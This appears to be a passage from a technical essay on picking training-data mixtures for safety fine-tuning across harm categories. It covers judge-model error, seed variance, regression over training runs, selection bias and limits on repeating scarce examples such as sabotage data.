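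Advice in regulated fields such as finance seems especially hard to judge. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six judge models and found them more reliable on violence than on such advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges accepted far more. High agreement can also be misleading. Another judge gave the same safety verdict across six languages for 99% of the advice responses, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because nearly all its verdicts were the same.

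The developer could use human labels on a sample of responses from each category to estimate s and f and correct the rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers similar corrections and warns against calculating statistics from raw judge scores. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for judge error, a limitation Zbib and colleagues acknowledge in their own intervals. Their main judge agreed with human labels on 88.7% of 300 responses.

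The developer should also count the responses that the judge refuses to score. In one of the tests that Menezes and colleagues used, the judge refused to score two of the six safety prompts, whatever the model answered. The average therefore covered only four prompts, with no warning that two were missing, and the same problem affected eight of the project's earlier result files. A judge might refuse most often in categories such as dangerous biology, which already have too few prompts.

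Graded scores can reduce the number of prompts needed, but only if the mixture affects partly harmful responses in the same way as fully harmful ones. Suppose a judge gives 1 to a fully harmful response, 0.5 to a partly harmful one and 0 to a safe one. If a better mixture cuts fully harmful responses from 10% to 5% and partly harmful ones from 20% to 10%, detecting the improvement in the average score takes about 140 prompts. If partly harmful responses stay at 20%, it takes about 590, more than the 430 needed when the developer counts only fully harmful responses.

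### Training seeds

Two training runs that start from the same model and use the same data can also differ in safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on general instruction data and repeated each run with five seeds. They measured safety with SORRY-Bench, which has ten harmful requests in each of 44 categories. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of the requests after training with one seed and 82% with another. Randomness in the responses alone would usually produce a spread of no more than about five points among five runs, so training probably caused part of this nine-point gap. However, this was the largest gap among many comparisons, and the largest is more likely to be inflated by chance.

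Their data contained no safety examples, and results from safety fine-tuning look more stable. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three safety recipes on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The unsafe rate differed between seeds by at most 2.3 points, and over-refusal on the XSTest benchmark differed by up to 8.0 points. Both differences were much smaller than the main effects of changing the data. Zbib and colleagues used thousands of test prompts and found standard deviations across three seeds of at most 0.57 points for over-refusal and 1.10 points for refusal of harmful prompts.

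These are overall rates, and individual categories probably vary more, because averaging over many categories hides changes that cancel out. Having few prompts also makes it hard to separate the effect of the seed from sampling noise. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports refusal rates of 20% and 40% for two training runs with identical settings, but the test had only ten prompts, so the gap was two responses.

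A developer who starts from one base model avoids the variation that comes from pretraining, which is larger than the variation from the post-training seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates among 150 models to the choice of pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

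### Combining the runs in a regression

A regression uses all 27 runs to estimate the effect of the weights, so the developer does not have to judge each mixture by its own 50 prompts. For one harm category, a linear formula has eight constants: a starting rate and the effects of seven free weights. The average error variance of its predictions for the 27 tested mixtures is 8/27 that of a single measurement. The square root of 8/27 is 0.54, so a standard error of 4.2 points falls to about 2.3. The binomial regression described earlier has the same number of free constants and should reduce the error by a similar amount.

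Adding the variation between seeds shows whether to pay for more runs or more prompts. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, R the number of runs and n the number of prompts per category, the typical error of a prediction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{R}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{u(1-u)}{n}\right)}$$

The table assumes a true unsafe rate of 10% and a $\sigma$ of 2 points, and gives the error in points.

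| Training runs | 50 prompts per category | 200 prompts | 430 prompts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 54 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 108 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With 50 prompts, most of the error comes from testing, so increasing to 200 prompts reduces the error more than doubling the number of runs does. Adding prompts beyond 200 helps less, because it doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. The formula assumes that each run is tested on a new sample of prompts. Testing every run on the same prompts would make comparisons between mixtures somewhat more precise than the table suggests.

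The calculation also assumes that the formula has the right shape, and adding prompts can't correct a wrong shape. The errors are larger than average for extreme mixtures, such as one with 60% sabotage data, which is another reason to use a penalty like the one in *Olmix*.

Related categories can share information too. In partial pooling, the developer moves each category's estimate towards the average of all categories, and moves it further when the measurement is noisy:

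$$\hat u_i = \bar u + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

Here $u_i$ is the measured rate, $\bar u$ the average, $s_i$ the standard error and τ the spread of the true rates. Suppose the average is 8%, the measured rate for sabotage is 16%, its standard error is 4.2 points and τ is 3 points. The fraction is about one third, and the pooled estimate for sabotage is 10.7%. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) uses the same idea to stabilize estimates of treatment benefit in small groups of patients.

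Pooling reduces the average error but can hide a category that really does differ from the others. In the HELM Safety audit, Stewart and colleagues found that correlations across models were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85 among HarmBench's non-copyright harm domains, but only 0.34 to 0.64 between those domains and copyright. They suggest that reproducing copyrighted text depends more on what a model has memorised than on whether it tends to refuse. On this evidence, a developer could reasonably pool fraud with cyber-attack but keep copyright separate. For a rare and severe harm such as sabotage, writing more test prompts would be safer than relying on a pooled estimate, which assumes that sabotage resembles the other categories.

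### Choosing the best of 27

Choosing the mixture with the best score also tends to overstate its safety. Suppose all 27 mixtures are equally good, with a true unsafe rate of 10% in every category. If each mixture gets its own prompts, the average over eight categories has a standard error of 4.2/√8, or 1.5 points. The best of 27 random draws is typically about 2.0 standard errors better than the average, so the winning mixture would appear about 3 points safer than the others. If the mixtures share prompts, this false gain would shrink to about 2 points by Wang's rule of thumb.

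The problem is worse for single categories. The lowest fraud result among the 27 mixtures would usually be one or two unsafe responses out of 50, although the expected number is five. A worst-category objective is biased in the opposite direction, upward, because the highest of eight noisy measurements would average about 16% even though every true rate is 10%.

*The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example, though it optimized a model's safety instructions rather than its training data. The researchers used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to select versions of the instructions that seemed to reduce both successful attacks and over-refusal, then tested those versions on another 100 pairs. In the test, they sampled five responses per prompt and had a judge model classify each response five times. With one method, 65 versions looked better on both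 measures during selection, but only 31 still did on the new prompts. With two other methods, 10 of 11 held up. If a version had no real advantage and the errors in the two measures were independent, it would still look better on both about a quarter of the time, so some of the 31 may also have passed by luck.

A fresh test set removes the bias from choosing mixtures that happened to suit the original prompts. The developer could test the three most promising mixtures, along with the proportional and uniform baselines, on 430 new harmful prompts per category. This takes about 17,200 responses, fewer than the 21,600 in the original search. If the developer then picks the best of the five, its score will again be slightly too favorable, but much less so than when choosing among 27 mixtures with 50 prompts per category.

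The winning mixture may also have had a lucky training seed, so the developer should retrain it as well as retest it. If the average unsafe rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power in a standard t-test takes about six runs of each mixture, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 17. For comparison, Liang and colleagues used 12 seeds in *DataFlex-RL*, and Zhang, Wang and Li used five or ten. At 4.7 GPU-hours per run, comparing two mixtures with 17 runs each would take about 160 GPU-hours, more than the 126 for the whole search.

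## Small categories and repeated examples

The last of the six premises is that every category has enough data to fill whatever weight a method gives it. If category i has $N_i$ examples and weight $w_i$, and the safety part of the run consists of R draws, the average number of passes over its examples is

$$r_i = \frac{w_i R}{N_i}$$

In the invented dataset, R is 4,000, so uniform weights give each category 500 draws, or 6.25 passes over the 80 sabotage examples. Longer training with three times as many draws would raise this to about 19 passes.

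### Limits on the number of passes

A developer who wants at most k passes over any category can turn the formula around:

$$w_i \le \frac{k N_i}{R}$$

With k = 4, sabotage can make up at most 8% of the safety draws, dangerous biology and chemistry at most 12%, and self-harm at most 20%. The other five categories have limits of 30% or more. If training were three times as long, the limit for sabotage would fall to 2.7%.

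In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues add this constraint to the search for the best mixture and compare three ways of applying it with k = 4. When they limited only the mixtures in the swarm, the optimization could still exceed the limit, and it chose a mixture that repeated one domain five times and had an average loss of 0.775 on the test tasks. The other two methods kept to four passes. Limiting only the final optimization gave a loss of 0.765, while limiting both gave 0.786, probably because the narrower swarm gave the regression less to learn from. A safety developer's swarm should therefore include some mixtures with more than 8% sabotage data, even if the final mixture can't have that much.

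The constraint changed the chosen mixture considerably. As Chen and colleagues loosened it by raising k from 2 to infinity, the weight of software development text rose steadily and that of literature fell. They conclude that literature's larger share under tight limits mainly made up for the shortage of more useful text. With harm categories, a limit on sabotage could likewise shift weight to cyber-attack, in which case a high weight for cyber-attack wouldn't show that its examples are especially valuable.

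Pretraining needs an explicit limit on repetition partly because a small proxy trains on too few tokens to repeat much data, so its results don't show how much harm repetition does. Full-length searches on the target model avoid this problem. If ten passes over the sabotage examples do damage, the runs with ten passes should have higher unsafe rates. But 50 test prompts may be too few to detect the difference, so a limit is still a sensible precaution.

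UniMax, a rule from multilingual pretraining, uses the same limit without any search. As Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, describe it, UniMax minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{w_i R}{N_i}\le k \text{ for every } i$$

The sum of squares is smallest when all weights are equal, so UniMax gives the most even mixture possible within the limit. The table shows UniMax applied to the invented dataset.

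| Harm category | At most 1 pass | At most 2 passes | At most 4 passes | No limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 30.0% | 16.25% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Cyber-attack | 22.5% | 16.25% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Privacy | 17.5% | 16.25% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Harassment | 12.5% | 16.25% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Illegal goods | 7.5% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Self-harm | 5.0% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Dangerous biology and chemistry | 3.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
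| Sabotage | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 12.5% |

A limit of one pass gives the proportional weights, since the 4,000 draws then use every example once. Without a limit, the weights are uniform.

Held and colleagues compared nine ways of setting pretraining weights on models with up to 4.1 billion parameters. Near-uniform mixtures did well when data were plentiful and badly when they were scarce, and near-proportional mixtures did the reverse. UniMax had the best average rank in both conditions, ahead of DoReMi and another learned method. The researchers improved on UniMax by adding estimates of how useful each source was, which suggests that measuring usefulness can help once there is a limit on repetition. For harm categories, UniMax would be a better baseline than uniform weights, and it takes almost no computation.

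### How many passes are safe

The usual limit of four passes comes from pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over a fixed collection were nearly as good as new data. Further passes helped less and less, and stopped helping at around 40. But they repeated all of the training data, while in the invented example sabotage is a small part of a mixture in which most of the data appears only once.

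In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out over 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce source, such as German text, with an effectively unlimited one, such as English web text. They measured the loss on the scarce source. The best number of passes over the scarce source rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. They think the fresh text acts as a regularizer, keeping the model from fitting the repeated text too closely. Larger models started to overfit sooner but still reached a lower loss than small ones.

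Their formula for the value of repeated data, which they adapted from Muennighoff and colleagues, is

$$N_{\text{effective}} = N\left[1 + r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

where r is the number of passes and $r_1$ is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repeats lose their value. If $r_1$ were 15, the 500 sabotage draws would be worth about 434 different examples. If it were 3, they would be worth about 278, and no amount of repetition could make the 80 examples worth more than 320. Nobody seems to have fitted $r_1$ for safety data. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning law has no such term, so it would count the 500 draws as 500 different examples.

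Fine-tuning experiments have given conflicting results about repeating examples. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on four commercial tasks for one to eight passes over 5,000 examples. Held-out loss was lowest at about two passes and then rose. For the same total number of draws, using 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Judge-model scores on the tasks themselves did not fall, even after eight passes, but general instruction following often got worse. On one task, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on IFEval fell from 73% after two passes to 34% after eight.

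Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* that, with the number of training steps fixed, repeating a small set of long worked solutions can work better than training once on a larger set. An Olmo model trained for 128 passes on 400 examples beat one trained for a single pass on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on three reasoning tests. Most of the gain came within the first 16 passes or so, by which time the model had nearly memorized the training examples. A smaller Qwen model got worse after about eight passes. Part of the benefit came from the models learning to finish their answers. The Olmo models completed 24% of their answers after one pass and 89% after 32.

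The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. In O'Neill and colleagues' main experiment, more passes also meant more training steps, and one of their additional runs suggests that prolonged training at a high learning rate caused part of the loss in instruction following. Raising the weight of the sabotage category does not lengthen the run, so in this respect it is closer to Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment. Neither group used safety data, but if repetition brings out abilities the model already has, as Kopiczko and colleagues suggest, then repeating examples could strengthen a refusal the model can already give, but would be less likely to teach it to recognize an unfamiliar kind of sabotage.

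A developer could test this on a category with plenty of examples. Fraud has 1,200, so the developer could keep the number of draws at 500 and take them from 500, 125, 80 or 25 different examples, which gives 1, 4, 6.25 or 20 passes. If the unsafe rate on new fraud prompts rises between 4 and 20 passes, the limit should lie in that range. The four runs would take about 19 GPU-hours at the rate estimated earlier, though 50 test prompts would again be too few. The result might not apply to sabotage if the model already has much more knowledge of fraud than of sabotage.

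### A possible case of overfitting

Repetition may have hurt performance when Li and colleagues reweighted Tulu 3. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their method raised the share of precise instruction-following data from 2.05% to 15.63%. The total amount of data stayed the same, so each of these examples appeared over seven times as often as before. The table gives the scores on IFEval, which tests this skill.

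| Model | Original weights | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Learned weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5 | 51.9 | 42.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.7 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 61.3 |

Both Llama models got worse at the skill whose data had been given more weight. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the repeated examples, and expect that new synthetic examples would work better than repetition. Held-out loss would not have revealed the problem in the larger model. Its perplexity on precise instruction following improved from 2.167 to 2.056, while its IFEval score fell by 14 points.

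Repetition is probably not the whole explanation. When every domain had the same number of examples, this one had 10.43% of the tokens, less than in the learned mixture, yet the Llama scores were lower. When every domain had the same number of tokens, its share was 16.67%, and Qwen's score rose by 3.5 points while the larger Llama model's fell by 18.6. Either repetition affects the models very differently, or changes in the other five domains also affected the scores.

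### Short runs that repeat too little

Repetition can also mislead a search that uses short training runs. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small high-quality collection, either Wikipedia articles or medical abstracts, with web text that never ran out. They searched for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the small collection, first in short runs and then in runs of about 3.8 billion tokens.

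For the largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture in the short run was 100% Wikipedia. The short run had 232 million tokens and the Wikipedia collection has 117 million, so this mixture made only about two passes through the articles. In the full run it would have made 32. The best mixture for the full run had only 15% Wikipedia, or about five passes. The short run overestimated the best weight because it repeated the articles far less than the full run would at the same weight.

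Zhou and colleagues correct this by shrinking the data along with the run. If the short run has 1/S of the training tokens T, it also uses only 1/S of each source. A source with n tokens and weight h then gets

$$\frac{h\,(T/S)}{n/S} = \frac{hT}{n}$$

passes, the same number as in the full run. The table shows how far the best mixture in a run of one-sixteenth length was from the best full-length mixture, in percentage points of web text.

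| Model parameters | Wikipedia, all data | Wikipedia, reduced data | Medical, all data | Medical, reduced data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 million | 25 | 55 | 30 | 50 |
| 124 million | 65 | 20 | 65 | 20 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 | 75 | 10 |
| 757 million | 75 | 5 | 65 | 10 |
| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 | 70 | 15 |

The correction worked for every model except the smallest. That model needed about 24 passes over Wikipedia in the full run, and the reduced collection had too little text for it to learn from.

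Zhou and colleagues also got accurate results from ordinary short runs by repeating the search at two lengths and extrapolating the trend. For the largest model and Wikipedia, the error was 9 points, compared with 10 for the correction, but each mixture used about 19% of the full run's tokens instead of 6%. The main benefit of the correction is that a single short length can be enough, but it was not enough when the mixture included both small collections. The search then needed two lengths to find the best mixture for the 757-million-parameter model, and four to come close for the 124-million-parameter model. Most of the results come from one run per mixture, and the experiments measured only loss.

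If the developer in the invented example shortens the search runs to a quarter of the full length, with 1,000 safety draws, uniform weights give 1.6 passes over the sabotage examples, so the search will understate the risk of a high weight. To match the full run's 6.25 passes, the developer would have to use 20 sabotage examples and 300 fraud examples. Twenty examples may well be too few to represent sabotage, which would repeat the failure of the 30-million-parameter model. With eight scarce sources instead of two, a single short length would probably not be enough either. Full-length runs on the target model avoid these problems.

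### Share, count and loss multiplier

When a search returns a weight of 12.5% for sabotage, the developer still has to decide how to implement it. The developer can choose how often training draws a sabotage example, how many distinct examples it draws from, and how much to multiply the loss on each draw. Having more distinct examples makes the draws more varied. The table shows three ways to give sabotage about the same total influence on training.

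| Method | Draws | Distinct examples | Loss multiplier | Draws per example × multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeat the examples | 500 | 80 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Multiply their loss | 80 | 80 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Write new examples | 500 | 500 | 1 | 1 |

The second method draws each example only once, but it pushes the model just as hard towards the same 80 responses, in fewer and larger steps. A limit on passes should therefore apply to the product in the last column. This matters for methods such as *FastMix* and the reweighting version of AutoMixAlign, which express the weights as loss multipliers.

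Li and colleagues also use multipliers, but they apply them to the validation loss, where they work like severity weights. These multipliers change the search's objective, not how much each training example changes the model.

Only the third method adds information about sabotage, and O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of new and repeated examples supports using it. It also takes more work. If about half of the generated examples pass quality checks, as in *AgentDoG*, the developer would have to generate about 800 to get the missing 420.

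An easier option is to define the category more broadly, for instance by adding cyber-attack examples that involve power stations. Slightly less suitable data can be better than many repeats. When Sedova and colleagues tried something similar with web text, repeating only the top 1% by quality gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens, while using roughly the top 10% gave 2.33.

### Reading a low weight

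A search may also give sabotage a low weight because there are few examples of it, even if sabotage matters and the model handles it badly. In the experiments by Sedova and colleagues, the best weight for the smallest German collection was only 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters, although their only goal was to reduce loss on German text. The collection was so small that a higher weight would have repeated it too often.

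Poor data can have the same effect. If many of the 80 sabotage examples had harmful reference responses, as some examples in BeaverTails do, the best weight for them could be close to zero, no matter how dangerous sabotage is.

The unsafe rate after training helps distinguish these cases. If the model rarely complies with new sabotage requests and the test prompts are hard enough to reveal failures, a low weight is probably right, because the model already responded safely before training or learned to do so from other categories. If the unsafe rate is still high, the developer should look at the data before accepting the weight. A weight exactly at the 8% limit also suggests scarcity, since the search would probably have produced a higher weight without the limit.

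Two more runs at the same weight can help find the cause. In one, the developer adds 80 new sabotage examples of similar quality, which halves the number of passes. In the other, the developer keeps the original 80 requests but corrects any bad responses. An improvement in the first run suggests that there were too few examples, and an improvement in the second suggests that the responses were poor. If neither run helps, the model may lack the knowledge to recognize the danger, as Tan and colleagues found with drug names, and a different weight is unlikely to fix that.
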